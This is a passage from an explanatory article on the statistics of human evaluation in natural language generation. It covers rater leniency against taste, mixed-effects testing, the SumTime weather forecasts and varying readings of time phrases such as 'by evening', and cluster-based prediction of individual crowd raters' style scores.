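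This analysis used only the system as a predictor and did not account for who gave each score. Differences in leniency among the sixty users add to the scatter around each average, which makes the test less sensitive. But a person who dislikes SPoT's style will give it twenty low scores, and the analysis treats these as twenty independent pieces of evidence, which makes false positives more likely.

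Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured the second effect. They had sixty crowd workers score automatic summaries, then fitted a model to the scores that allowed workers to differ in harshness and in which system they preferred. They used this model to simulate studies in which all the systems were equally good, with 100 documents and three scores per summary. A t-test at the 5% level should find a difference between systems in 5% of such studies. It found a difference in about 40% when the same three people scored everything, and in about 8% when sixty people shared the scoring.

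Rambow and colleagues had sixty raters, so they were less at risk from this problem. Their analysis was also normal for the field, and remained so for a long time. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarisers from 2017 to 2019. They found that 34 relied on t-tests or ANOVA and 47 used no statistical test, and they knew of no summarisation evaluation that used a mixed-effects model.

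Ignoring who gave each rating still distorts results when there are many raters. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled the ratings of 123 people who had each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They compared two simulated models, one slightly worse than the other, using 5,000 ratings and measuring accuracy against the majority label. The p-value was 0.045 when each simulated study kept the same raters across conversations, as real studies do, and 0.019 when it drew raters separately for each conversation, as if no rater had judged more than one.

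Having only 20 dialogue points may limit the results from the sixty colleagues more than the number of raters does. Each system contributed one sentence per dialogue point, so its average rests on 20 sentences however many people score them. SPoT's lead over the better rule-based planner is 0.38 rating points, almost seven standard errors if all the ratings are independent. But if the quality of a system's sentences varies between dialogue points with a standard deviation of 0.5, that variation alone would give the lead a standard error of about 0.16. The lead would then be only 2.4 standard errors, though the gap of 1.28 between the templates and the random planner would still be very clear.

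Some ratings also counted more than once. When two systems produced the same sentence, the colleagues saw it only once, yet each system still has 1,200 ratings. In the Newark-to-Dallas example, SPoT and one of the rule-based planners produced the same question.

### Working out what F = 1.2 tested

The 2001 and 2002 papers both compared systems. Walker and colleagues first reported a comparison of users in 2007, when they wrote that sixty users who rated seven systems for 20 content plans showed "significant differences in user perceptions of utterance quality" (F = 1.2, p < 0.002). The 2001 paper lists only six systems, and the seventh is probably the set of judges' favourites from the journal version.

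F is a ratio of two estimates of variance, and it is close to 1 when the effect under test is absent. Whether an F of 1.2 is surprisingly high depends on the degrees of freedom, which the paper does not report. The table gives them for each effect that Walker and colleagues might have tested, based on 8,400 ratings (60 users, seven systems, 20 points), with the variation left over within each user's scores for each system treated as random error.

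| Effect | Degrees of freedom | p if F = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| User (leniency) | 59 | 0.14 |
| User by system | 59 × 6 = 354 | 0.007 |
| User by dialogue point | 59 × 19 = 1,121 | below 0.0001 |

A simple difference in leniency between users does not fit the reported result. Even if F was just under 1.25 and Walker and colleagues rounded it down, p would be about 0.09. So small an F would also be strange if users differed in leniency, because with 140 scores from each user, a standard deviation of only 0.3 points in leniency between users would have given an F of about 8.

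The user-by-system interaction fits well, because an F of 1.24, which rounds to 1.2, gives p just under 0.002. On this reading, the sixty users differed in which systems they preferred, and the result is better evidence of differences in taste than the paired test on A and B. This is a reconstruction, and Walker and colleagues may have used another model.

If it is right, however, the differences are small. Each user's average for a system rests on 20 scores, so the expected value of F is roughly

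$$F \approx 1 + \frac{20\,\sigma_{us}^2}{\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_{us}$ is the standard deviation of users' particular liking for a system and $\sigma_e$ that of the random error. With F = 1.24 and random error of about 1.2 points, $\sigma_{us}$ comes to about 0.13 points on the five-point scale. A recent study of synthetic speech in Chinese, *Audio Turing Test* (2025), also found small preferences of this kind. It estimated a standard deviation of 0.234 for raters' leniency and 0.108 for their liking of particular speech systems.

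Differences in taste of 0.13 points matter only when two systems are nearly tied. With such differences, about 37% of users would really prefer SPoT to the templates, which lead it by 0.06 points on average. About 2% would prefer the better rule-based planner to SPoT, which leads it by 0.38 points. Practically nobody would prefer the random planner to the templates.

These figures concern systems, not individual wordings. A user might strongly dislike certain sentences without favouring any system, because every planner produces some of them. The calculation counts such dislikes as random error, so the sixty users may have disagreed more about particular sentences than the 0.13 points suggests.

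### Two judges' taste, sixty readers

The same experiment contains evidence that people's tastes overlap a good deal. SPoT learned its ranking from two judges, who according to Walker, Rambow and Rogati were the journal article's first two authors. The judges' scores took only three person-days to collect, yet with sixty other people SPoT came within 0.06 points of templates that AT&T had refined over about 18 months. If tastes in wording were mostly individual, a ranker fitted to two people should have done poorly with the sixty.

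The sixty users gave lower scores than the judges. The judges had given SPoT's choices an average of 4.56 and their own favourites 4.82, while the sixty users gave them 3.88 and 3.76. Walker, Rambow and Rogati suggest that the difference may reflect individual variation, or that the judges were deliberately using the whole scale.

The way versions were selected may also help explain why scores fell. Chance and the judges' particular tastes probably raise the score of whichever version ranks first of twenty, and neither carries over to new readers. SPoT's choices should be less affected, because its rules draw on what many highly scored versions have in common. The scores of the judges' favourites did fall further, by 1.06 points compared with 0.68 for SPoT. But the two falls are not strictly comparable, because the judges scored versions of 100 turns and the sixty users saw only 20 points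 in the dialogues. The sixty also did not rate SPoT significantly higher than the favourites.

The texts may be one reason this result differs from that for A and B, whose scores for recommendations could not predict each other. SPoT's turns confirm a few details and ask a question, such as when the caller wants to fly from Newark to Dallas. Walker and colleagues describe such turns as considerably simpler than restaurant recommendations, which argue for a claim and can put it before or after the evidence. Raters therefore have less to disagree about in SPoT's turns.

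The other reason is that an average can hide disagreement. A mean of 3.88 across sixty people could come from everyone mildly liking SPoT, or from a majority who love it and a minority who don't. SPoT's scores varied more than the templates' (a standard deviation of 1.27 against 1.11), but this doesn't show that people disagreed, because a mixture of good and bad sentences would also widen the spread.

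### Choosing a test for two groups of raters

Researchers often want to compare two rater populations, such as experts and crowd workers, who have scored the same texts. The right test depends on what the researchers want to generalise to and whether they care about average scores or preferences.

| Question | Suitable test | What it treats as the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Would these same raters differ in average score on new texts? | Paired t-test or Wilcoxon signed-rank test, text by text | Texts |
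| Would new raters from the two populations differ in average score on these texts? | Two-sample t-test on each rater's average | Raters |
| Would new raters differ in average score on new texts? | Mixed-effects model | Texts and raters |
| Do the populations prefer different texts? | Test of the interaction, or of pairwise choices | Depends on the design |

The first two can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose three experts and three crowd workers each score 50 texts. The experts' averages are 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8, and the crowd workers' are 3.4, 3.9 and 4.1, a difference of 0.4 points between the groups. A text-by-text comparison subtracts the experts' average from the crowd workers' average for each text. If these 50 differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, t is 3.5 and p is below 0.001. A rater-by-rater comparison tests the three expert averages against the three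 crowd averages, which gives a t of 1.3 with 4 degrees of freedom and a p of about 0.27.

Both calculations are correct. These six people would very probably differ again on another 50 texts, but their ratings are weak evidence that experts in general are stricter than crowd workers. A paper that reports only the first test does not have enough evidence for general claims about "experts" and "crowd workers".

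Psychologists long dealt with this by running one analysis by participants and another by items. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a meta-analysis of experiments on reasoning, explains that classical ANOVA can treat either participants or items as a sample, but not both at once. Mixed-effects models have largely made the double analysis unnecessary.

When scores are far from a bell curve, researchers often replace the paired t-test with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It drops the zero differences, ranks the rest by size regardless of sign, and compares the rank total of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. For A and B's ten ratings, seven differences remain. The positive ones have a rank total of 7 and the negative ones 21, so p is about 0.28. For B and the invented rater C, all nine remaining differences are positive and p is about 0.004. The Wilcoxon test leads to the same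 two misleading conclusions as the t-test because it also tests whether one rater's scores tend to be higher.

Dropping the assumption of a bell curve does not solve the problem of dependent ratings either. Steen and Markert repeated their simulations with approximate randomisation, which does not assume one, and it also produced far too many false positives.

One can test whether two populations prefer different texts by comparing their choices instead of their scores, so that leniency doesn't affect the result. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, developed a test for whether each item's probability of beating each other item is the same in both populations. With a related test for rankings, they found that preferences for kinds of sushi differed significantly by age, gender and region. They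 also proved that, without further assumptions about preferences, the pairwise test needs more than one comparison of each pair from each population. The theory assumes that all comparisons are independent, so treating dozens of choices from the same person as independent would again overstate the evidence.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), a study of safety ratings for generated images, instead measures how much raters agree with members of their own demographic group and with members of other groups. If two groups have different tastes, agreement should be higher within them than between them.

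With scores, the direct approach is to test the interaction. *Skewed Score* recommends this for finding out whether graders disagree more on some items than on others, and a separate effect for each grader for finding out who is lenient. For individual raters, the obstacle is the same as with Rosa and Tom, because each person has to provide more than one observation per condition. Barr (2013) describes this requirement for experiments in general in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*. However, a condition can be a kind of text rather than a single text, in which case one score per text is enough, as long as each person scores several texts of each kind.

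Four of the ten Chanpen Thai versions (6, 7, 4 and 9) contain a sentence that joins at least three clauses with commas and "and".

| | Versions with a long string of clauses | Other versions | Effect of the long string |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's mean score | 1.75 | 3.50 | −1.75 |
| B's mean score | 4.25 | 2.83 | +1.42 |

A marks the long strings down by 1.75 points and B marks them up by 1.42. A two-sample t-test of whether these effects differ compares the A − B differences for the four versions with long strings (−3, −3, −2, −2) with those for the other six (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2). It gives t = −6.7 with 8 degrees of freedom and p < 0.001. The paired test found no significant difference in the same ten pairs of scores. Choosing the feature after looking at the scores makes this p-value much too small. A fair test would choose the feature in advance and use versions of other plans.

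The method also extends to populations. The effect of long strings is calculated separately for each expert and each crowd worker, and a two-sample t-test compares the two sets of effects. Each rater contributes a single number that does not depend on their leniency, so multiple ratings from one person are no longer treated as independent evidence.

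## Weather forecasts: when people attach different meanings to the same words

A rater-by-item interaction shows that two people respond differently to a wording, but it doesn't show why. A and B probably differed in taste, since the versions of a restaurant text used nearly the same words for each fact. When the words vary, two readers may also disagree about a sentence because they interpret it differently. In the SumTime project, researchers at the University of Aberdeen built a program that writes weather forecasts for North Sea oil rigs. While building it, they found that professional forecasters disagreed about what time "by evening" refers to.

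### Working out what a forecaster meant

In *Exploiting a parallel TEXT*, Sripada, Reiter and colleagues describe the project's collection of 1,119 forecasts, which five meteorologists wrote for real clients between 2000 and 2002. For 1,045 of these, the collection also includes the computer simulation's predictions of wind speed and direction, at three-hour intervals, that the meteorologists looked at while writing. Forecasters rarely give clock times and have no standard list of time phrases.

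Comparing a forecast with its data can show which time a phrase refers to. *Human Variation and Lexical Choice* (Reiter and Sripada, 2002) gives the example of a forecast that the wind would turn south-southwest at 10–14 knots "by midday" and southwest at 24–28 knots "by evening". In the simulation, a south-southwesterly wind of 10–14 knots first occurs at 1200, so "by midday" means 1200. A southwesterly wind of 24–28 knots first occurs at 0000, so this forecaster's "by evening" apparently means midnight.

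In *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases*, Reiter and Sripada applied an improved version of this method to the whole collection. Their program split the wind statements into 8,198 phrases, of which 3,654 had a time phrase, a known author and matching data files, and met a few other conditions. It then searched for a predicted wind that matched each phrase, with a speed inside the stated range and a direction within 12 degrees. If several matched, it chose the one closest to the middle of the speed range. This gave a single time for 2,539 phrases. Reiter and Sripada checked the program on phrases with an obvious meaning, such as "by midnight" or "by 0600", and it found the expected time in 86% of cases.

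The table shows how often each forecaster used "by evening" for each time. (The paper prints a total of 37 for F1, but the counts add up to 47.)

| Forecaster | 1800 | 2100 | 0000 | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 30 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 47 |
| F2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 22 |
| F3 | 2 | 8 | 80 | 1 | 91 |
| F4 | 27 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 34 |
| F5 | 13 | 11 | 14 | 4 | 42 |

Forecasters F1 and F4 usually used "by evening" to mean 1800, while F3 nearly always used it to mean midnight. Errors in the matching cannot explain this gap, because the same program matched "by midday" to 1200 in 191 of 239 uses, with little difference between forecasters. F5 used "by evening" about equally often for 1800, 2100 and midnight, so some of the variation is within one person's usage. That variation may be random or depend on something the analysis left out. Reiter and Sripada found no sign that the meaning changed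 with the season.

Readers also disagree about what "by evening" means. *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, an article Reiter wrote for the language-generation company Arria, reports that some people took it to mean 1800, others 2100 and others midnight. A few thought it depended on when the sun sets or when people eat. Nearly everyone agreed that "by midnight" meant 0000.

Some colleagues suspected this was peculiar to weather forecasting, so Reiter and Sripada asked 21 staff and postgraduates at their university which of several imaginary people "knows Java", a programming language. All 21 said no to someone who had only heard of it and yes to someone who wrote complex programs in it. They disagreed about someone who could write programs with loops and arrays, but only within a single class (one unit of a Java program). Thirteen said yes, and the other eight said no or were unsure.

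### Different words for the same data

People also chose different words for the same thing. For another part of the project, two experts on gas turbines each wrote short descriptions of the same 38 fragments of sensor data. They never produced the same description, although the descriptions averaged only about eight words. Often the difference was minor, as when one wrote "rise" and the other "increase". Only the first expert used "bathtub" and "dome", and only the second used "square wave" and "transient". Both used "oscillation" for the same six signals, but the second expert also used it for two more. Reiter and Sripada suggest that the two agreed about signals that closely resembled a sine wave and sometimes disagreed about the rest, but eight signals are too few to establish this.

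The forecasters differed in which words they chose and when they used them. Only one of them wrote "freshening" for a moderate increase in wind. When the wind was dropping and the next word was "variable", forecaster F2 wrote "easing" all 19 times, while forecaster F3 wrote "falling" 61 times out of 64. Reiter recalls that one forecaster said he used "easing" when the wind speed was low, and another when it was high.

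Combining the habits of several writers can produce rules that none of them follows. Reiter, Sripada and Robertson, in *Acquiring Correct Knowledge for Natural Language Generation*, first had their program learn the most common way of writing each wind speed. It learned to write "5" but "06", a mixture that would look wrong in a single forecast. Each forecaster was consistent about the leading zero. The mixture arose because F5, who left it out, wrote 122 of the 133 fives that had no zero, while F3, who included it, wrote 364 of the 531 sixes that had one. F3 preferred even numbers and so hardly ever wrote a five. The averaged restaurant model had the same fault when it rewarded each of two facts for coming first.

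### Why a difference in meaning is not a difference in taste

Suppose the simulation predicts strong wind at 1800 and the forecast uses the phrase "by evening". A rater who takes the phrase to mean midnight and can see the data will mark the sentence down as wrong, however well it reads. A rater who interprets it the same way but cannot see the data may find the sentence clear and give it a 5, without noticing the misunderstanding. Raters may therefore give a low score because of meaning rather than style, or a high score to a text they have misunderstood.

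The two kinds of disagreement also have different consequences. Someone who dislikes relative clauses can still find the right restaurant. But the Aberdeen researchers worried that if a forecast used "by evening" to mean 1800 and the staff of a rig took it to mean midnight, they might plan to unload a supply boat at 2100, in heavy wind.

In the formula for a rating, the rater-by-item interaction includes both the rater's taste and what the rater takes the words to mean. The direct way to tell them apart is to ask readers what time they think a phrase such as "by evening" refers to. Arria's article recommends a questionnaire of this kind, since a developer's intuition only shows how the developer understands a word. Collecting the scores again doesn't separate taste from meaning, because a reader who takes "by evening" to mean midnight this week will probably do so next week. Cross-testing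 doesn't either, because a model could learn from a rater's scores to avoid the phrase without showing whether the rater found it ugly or inaccurate.

Whether two wordings are alternative realisations of the same content can depend on the reader. "By evening" and "by midnight" mean the same thing to a reader who understands them as F3 would, but not to one who understands them as F1 would.

### Choosing words that readers understand alike

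Reiter, Sripada and colleagues (2005), in *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*, made their program, SumTime-Mousam, more cautious and consistent than the human forecasters it was modelled on. They gave it fixed rules for turning data into words, and these rules avoided words that only a few people used or that different people interpreted differently. In one of its forecasts, for instance, the wind turns southwest "by early evening" (1800) and south-southwest "by midnight" (0000).

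Seventy-three readers of marine forecasts, recruited through professional contacts, then compared SumTime-Mousam's texts with the forecasters' (Reiter 2017, *NLG Evaluation*). The texts covered five weather situations, each in three versions: the forecaster's original, a forecast written entirely by the program, and a hybrid that expressed the forecaster's content in the program's wording. Readers saw two of the three versions and chose which was easier to read, more accurate or more appropriate, or said there was no difference.

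| Question | Version compared with the original | Chose this version | Saw no difference | Chose the original | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is easier to read? | Hybrid | 51% | 33% | 17% | below 0.0001 |
| | Program's own forecast | 41% | 23% | 36% | above 0.1 |
| Which is more accurate? | Hybrid | 45% | 19% | 36% | 0.1 or more |
| | Program's own forecast | 51% | 15% | 33% | 0.011 |
| Which is more appropriate? | Hybrid | 38% | 34% | 28% | 0.1 or more |
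| | Program's own forecast | 43% | 30% | 27% | 0.021 |

The comparison with the hybrid is the important one here because only the wording differed. Three times as many readers found the program's wording easier to read as found the forecaster's easier. According to Reiter's other lecture titled *NLG Evaluation*, the researchers had fixed two hypotheses in advance. They predicted that readers would find the program's wording easier to read and its complete forecasts more appropriate than the originals. Both results pass the threshold of 0.025 that Reiter set for two tests. The result for accuracy had a p-value of 0.011 but does not count as confirmed, because nobody had predicted it.

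Reiter and colleagues plausibly attribute the preference partly to better word choice. However, the program's wording differed from the forecasters' in several ways, including its verbs and how often it stated a time, so the experiment cannot show how much of the preference came from avoiding ambiguous phrases. Readers can also find a text easy to read and still misunderstand it. The human-written sample was small, with one text from each of five forecasters. The researchers took the first text each forecaster wrote after a set date, which rules out picking weak examples. Reiter also notes that the forecasters were writing under time pressure.

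A later experiment had a similar but less clear result. Reiter and Belz, in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, had nine experienced forecast readers and 21 other people score texts with the same content from 0 to 5. The experienced readers gave SumTime's wording an average of 3.82 and the forecasters' wording 3.22. The other people gave them 3.90 and 3.62. The difference between the two wordings was not significant in either group.

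### One wording for everyone or one for each reader

SumTime's rules are meant to produce wording that suits all readers, whereas individually trained planners, like those for A and B, fit the wording to each user. Developers need to know a lot about a user to do this. Reiter, Sripada and Williams (2003), in *Acquiring and Using Limited User Models in NLG*, knew of no system that did it in detail for more than a handful of real users, which they attributed to the difficulty of getting information about users.

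STOP, a program that wrote personal letters to smokers, relied on a four-page questionnaire because its developers thought smokers would spend at most 10 to 15 minutes on it. The questionnaire had boxes for common reasons why an earlier attempt to quit had failed, such as stress or weight gain, but no way to record that one smoker's promising attempt had ended when a relative died. In a trial with 2,553 smokers, 3.5% of those who received a personal letter stopped smoking, compared with 4.4% of those who received a standard letter. The trial gave no evidence that the tailoring helped, although the comparison isn't entirely fair because the group that received personal letters had more heavy smokers. STOP also tailored the content of its letters, not the fine points of wording.

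The weather forecasts could hardly be tailored to each reader, because many people on a rig read the same text. If the program used "by evening" to mean midnight because the crane operator understood it that way, it would mislead a colleague who took it to mean 1800. A single wording is better when a text has many readers, when little is known about them, or when a misunderstanding could be dangerous.

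Avoiding words that people interpret differently works only if a suitable alternative exists. English has "by midnight" for midnight but no common phrase for 0300, for which the forecasters mostly wrote "soon" or "later". The problem is worse with taste. If one user wants the claim first and another wants it last, no order will please both, and avoiding everything that anyone dislikes may leave nothing to say. Tailoring the text to each user makes more sense in such cases, provided that the text has one reader, whose preferences are stable and who will supply enough ratings or can simply state a preference. A wrong guess about taste also does less harm than a wrong guess about meaning.

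Readers can also learn how a system uses its words. Reiter and Sripada recommend keeping to widely shared meanings if people will read only one text, but allow a richer vocabulary if they will read many. They also suggest adding some redundant information while readers are still learning. Cao and Schuster's *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions* cites earlier experiments in which listeners quickly adjusted their understanding of vague expressions after observing how a speaker used them. This depends on using each phrase the same way every time, which a program can do. The rigs' human forecasts lacked this consistency because clients received texts from all five forecasters.

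A system can combine the two policies. SumTime-Mousam had fixed rules for most words but left a few choices as settings, including the leading zero and the amount of rain that counts as "heavy", which people in Scotland and the Middle East may judge differently. An experienced forecaster chose the rain setting for each group of clients. The clients knew better what "heavy" meant to them, but many might not have understood a question about millimetres per hour.

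## Crowd ratings of style: grouping raters who judge alike

A system can also fit its wording to groups of readers, which it can form automatically from their ratings. Dethlefs, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues (2014) tried this in *Cluster-based Prediction of User Ratings for Stylistic Surface Realisation*, using crowd workers' scores for short texts about restaurants. They wanted to predict the scores of people who had not rated anything yet, which individual models like those for A and B cannot do.

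### What the raters scored

All 1,361 texts came from people rather than generators. Professional reviewers wrote 450 for a listings website ("Located in the heart of Barnwell, Beluga is an excellent restaurant"). Crowd workers typed 334 recommendations with specified content. The other 577 were transcripts of users' spoken requests to a dialogue system, such as "I need an Italian restaurant with a moderate price range". Reviews and requests differ in content and purpose as well as wording, so the collection as a whole is not a set of alternative wordings of the same content.

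The raters, 167 people in the United States, scored texts from 1 to 5 for colloquialism ("could have been spoken"), politeness or friendliness, and naturalness ("could have been produced by a human"). The first two scales measure perceived style, not quality. Someone may find a review very colloquial and dislike it for that reason. Only naturalness comes close to a judgement of quality, and Dethlefs and colleagues treated it as a check on their texts. Two raters who disagree about colloquialism may therefore like the same sentences but attach different meanings to the word "colloquial", as the forecasters did with "by evening".

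On average, the spoken requests scored highest for colloquialism (4.29) and lowest for politeness (3.64), while the reviews scored lowest for colloquialism (3.38) and highest for politeness (4.35). The raters scored 3,849 texts in all, counting repeats, an average of about 23 texts per rater but fewer than three raters per text.

### An average correlation of 0.04

Dethlefs and colleagues measured agreement between raters on the texts that more than 20 people had scored. There were at most 124 such texts, assuming every text was rated at least once. Correlations between raters ranged from −0.55 to 0.79 and averaged 0.04, which is practically no agreement.

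The paper gives the standard deviation of these correlations as 0.95, which is impossible. The correlations range from −0.55 to 0.79, and a standard deviation can't exceed half the range, here 0.67, except in a sample of very few values. Perhaps someone calculated it from the two end points alone, since the usual sample formula then gives 0.95. We therefore don't know the true spread or how many raters agreed well.

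Leniency can't explain a low correlation between two raters across texts, because adding a point to all of one rater's scores leaves the correlation unchanged. The cause must be interaction, random error or a lack of real differences between the texts. A lack of real differences is quite likely here, since most averages were around 4, which left little room for one text to stand out.

Crowd workers can agree better than this about politeness. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 for 506 people who rated the politeness of 3,718 emails. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It also falls when raters differ in leniency, which makes the gap between 0.44 and 0.04 more striking. Emails probably vary more in politeness than restaurant texts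 do.

### Adding the rater's identity

Dethlefs and colleagues next tried to predict scores from features of the text. They began with 45 grammatical and lexical features plus single words and word pairs, and kept the eight that contributed significantly. These included the text's length, the depth of its clauses and the presence of negation. The only single word among the eight was "with", which also contributed to the models of A and B.

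They first predicted each text's average score from these features, then predicted individual scores with the rater's identity as an extra feature. The table gives the correlation r between predicted and actual scores and the typical error (root mean squared error) for a linear regression and a decision tree.

| Scale | What the model predicts | r, linear | r, tree | Error, linear | Error if every text gets the same score |
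|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colloquialism | Average score | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| | Individual score, knowing the rater | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| Naturalness | Average score | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| | Individual score, knowing the rater | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| Politeness | Average score | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| | Individual score, knowing the rater | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1.04 |

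For politeness, the linear model's correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.69. Dethlefs and colleagues concluded that ratings are "intrinsically coherent (not random)" and that they vary mainly between raters. The conclusion is true in one sense, because knowing the rater could not have helped if the scores were random, but the result doesn't show that the raters had different preferences.

A linear model normally handles identity by giving each rater a constant, $a_r$:

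$$\hat y_{ri} = \mu + a_r + \sum_k \theta_k f_k(i)$$

Here $f_k(i)$ is the value of feature $k$ for text $i$, and the weight $\theta_k$ is the same for everyone. Subtracting the predictions for two texts cancels $a_r$, so the model puts the texts in the same order for every rater and cannot represent differences in taste. Any improvement from including the rater came from leniency, or perhaps from which texts each rater saw. For example, a person who scored mostly reviews would give higher politeness scores on average than one who scored mostly requests.

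This explanation does not require extreme differences in leniency. Individual politeness scores had a variance of about 1.08 (1.04 squared), and the linear model left 0.58 unexplained, so it explained 0.50. Judging by the results for average scores, the text features contributed about 0.07 of that. Differences in leniency with a standard deviation of about 0.66 points would account for the remaining 0.43 without any difference in taste.

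The decision tree could have learned different rules for different raters, but it did hardly better than the linear model for politeness and worse for the other two scales. This is only weak evidence against differences in taste, because 23 texts per rater give a tree little data to learn from.

A second problem with the comparison is that one model predicts averaged scores and the other predicts individual scores. Individual scores vary more and are harder to predict, because averaging removes some of the random error. That is why the linear model's error for colloquialism rose from 0.85 to 1.05 even though its correlation improved. For a third method, a support vector machine, the correlation for colloquialism fell from 0.47 to 0.36. A fair test would predict the same individual scores with and without the rater's identity.

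Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran such a test on the email ratings and four other collections. They fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual ratings of new texts, and it did much better on all five collections when the input included an identifier for the rater. The model could in principle learn raters' tastes as well as their leniency, but the published scores do not separate the two.

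### Sorting raters into groups

A model that relies on raters' identities doesn't work for a new rater, so Dethlefs and colleagues replaced identities with clusters of raters who score similar texts similarly. They used spectral clustering, which works from a table of similarities between raters. The steps below follow the description of their chosen version in von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007).

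1. Describe each rater by three distributions: the word pairs in the texts they rated, the pairs of parts of speech, and the scores they gave.
2. Compare every two raters with a symmetric form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and add up the results for the three distributions. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i} + \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}\right)$$

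If one rater gives equal numbers of 4s and 5s and another gives a quarter 4s and three quarters 5s, the divergence between their score distributions is about 0.20. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

3. Turn low divergences into high similarities and put them in a matrix $S$. Add up each rater's similarities, place the sums on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and compute $L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$.
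4. For $k$ clusters, take the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues and write them side by side as columns. Each row now gives one rater's position in $k$ dimensions. Scale every row to length 1.
5. Group the rows with k-means, which assigns each row to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats until the groups settle.

The eigenvectors make the groups easier to find. If raters in different groups had no similarity, step 4 would place all members of a group at the same point.

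Dethlefs and colleagues say that their main clusters reflect preferences in wording, such as "restaurant in the city centre" versus "restaurant located in the city centre". They give no figures for this, and their method could easily group raters on other grounds. Two of the three distributions it compares describe the texts a rater happened to receive. The third describes the mix of scores, apparently without recording which text got which score. Suppose two raters score the same three texts, one giving 5, 3 and 1 and the other 1, 3 and 5. Their preferences are opposite, but all three divergences are zero, so the method would put them in the same cluster. It would treat two raters with the same preferences but different leniency as less alike.

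A more direct method compares raters on the texts they share. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, measured how often each pair of raters gave the same sentiment, emotion or hate speech label to the same text, corrected for chance, and clustered the raters by this agreement. They could form clusters in 15 collections, and in 11 of these, combining one model per cluster beat combining one model per rater. A cluster's model has more data to learn from, which matters when one rater has labelled 7,982 texts and another 676. But Belay and colleagues scored these predictions against the majority label, so the results do not show that clusters predict individual raters better.

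This method would hardly have worked on the 2014 crowd data. Each rater judged 23 of the 1,361 texts, so two raters would have shared fewer than one text on average if the texts had been assigned at random.

Three clusters were enough to beat the model of average scores significantly (p < 0.01). Differences in leniency could explain this too. If leniency follows a bell curve, dividing raters into strict, middling and generous thirds captures about 79% of its variance. In Dethlefs and colleagues' formula for scoring a text, the cluster seems to be just another feature of the linear model. If so, it can only move a group's predictions up or down together, like the rater's constant before it.

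Accuracy improved again at about 90 clusters, with correlations of 0.57 for colloquialism, 0.49 for naturalness and 0.59 for politeness, but it was still lower than with full identity. Dividing 167 people into 90 clusters also barely groups them, since the clusters average fewer than two raters each and at least 13 must contain only one.

### Predicting a new rater from a few scores

Dethlefs and colleagues first put each new rater in the largest cluster, then updated the choice of cluster after every score the rater gave. Before a rater had given any scores, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.38, averaged over the three scales. After one score it was 0.45, significantly better than the model of average scores (p < 0.001), and after about 30 scores it matched the result for known raters.

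A single low score reveals little about a rater's taste, because the rater may dislike that text or may just be strict, but it is quite informative about strictness. With the variances worked out above for politeness, the best estimate of a new rater's leniency is 43% of the gap between their first score and the predicted one. After 30 scores, it is 96% of the average gap. Leniency alone would therefore produce both the large gain from the first score and the later levelling off.

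The average rater scored only 23 texts, so the figure for 30 scores must come from the more active raters, who may not be typical.

Choices between two texts test taste better because leniency cancels out. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used two large collections of people's choices between chatbot answers. Their model gives each user a set of weights $w_u = \bar w + \delta_u$, where $\bar w$ is shared and $\delta_u$ is personal. They fitted the shared part to 140 users, froze it, and learned only $\delta_u$ for 60 new users from 5, 10, 25 or 50 choices.

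The personal weights never improved on the common ones. With five choices, they made predictions worse by 1.2 percentage points because they fitted noise. The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in two groups of users, accuracy rose from 0.54 to about 0.83. The method could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that their description of the answers does not capture.

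One score helped predict a new rater's judgments in 2014, but 50 choices did not in 2026. We would expect this difference if the 2014 result mostly reflected how lenient raters were, but the texts and methods differ too much to be sure.

Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the published code of an earlier method for predicting individual preferences. The code stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. After they fixed the bug, accuracy on new data fell from about 0.98 to 0.59.

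Background information about a new rater is a poor substitute for ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues found that adding age, gender, race and education to a model barely improved its predictions for people who were not in its training data. A system therefore has to learn from the new rater's own reactions, and should choose questions that are as informative as possible. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a way to do this for screen designs. The program starts by weighting all earlier users equally, asks the new user to compare the designs that should best show whom they resemble, and updates the weights after each answer. Walker and colleagues had earlier suggested much the same approach for restaurant texts.

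Asking for ratings also interrupts a conversation. In *Getting to Know Users*, Dethlefs, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues propose inferring reactions from behaviour instead, such as interruptions, hesitations or frowns. They had not yet tested this and expected people to differ in these signals too.

### Texts from four generators

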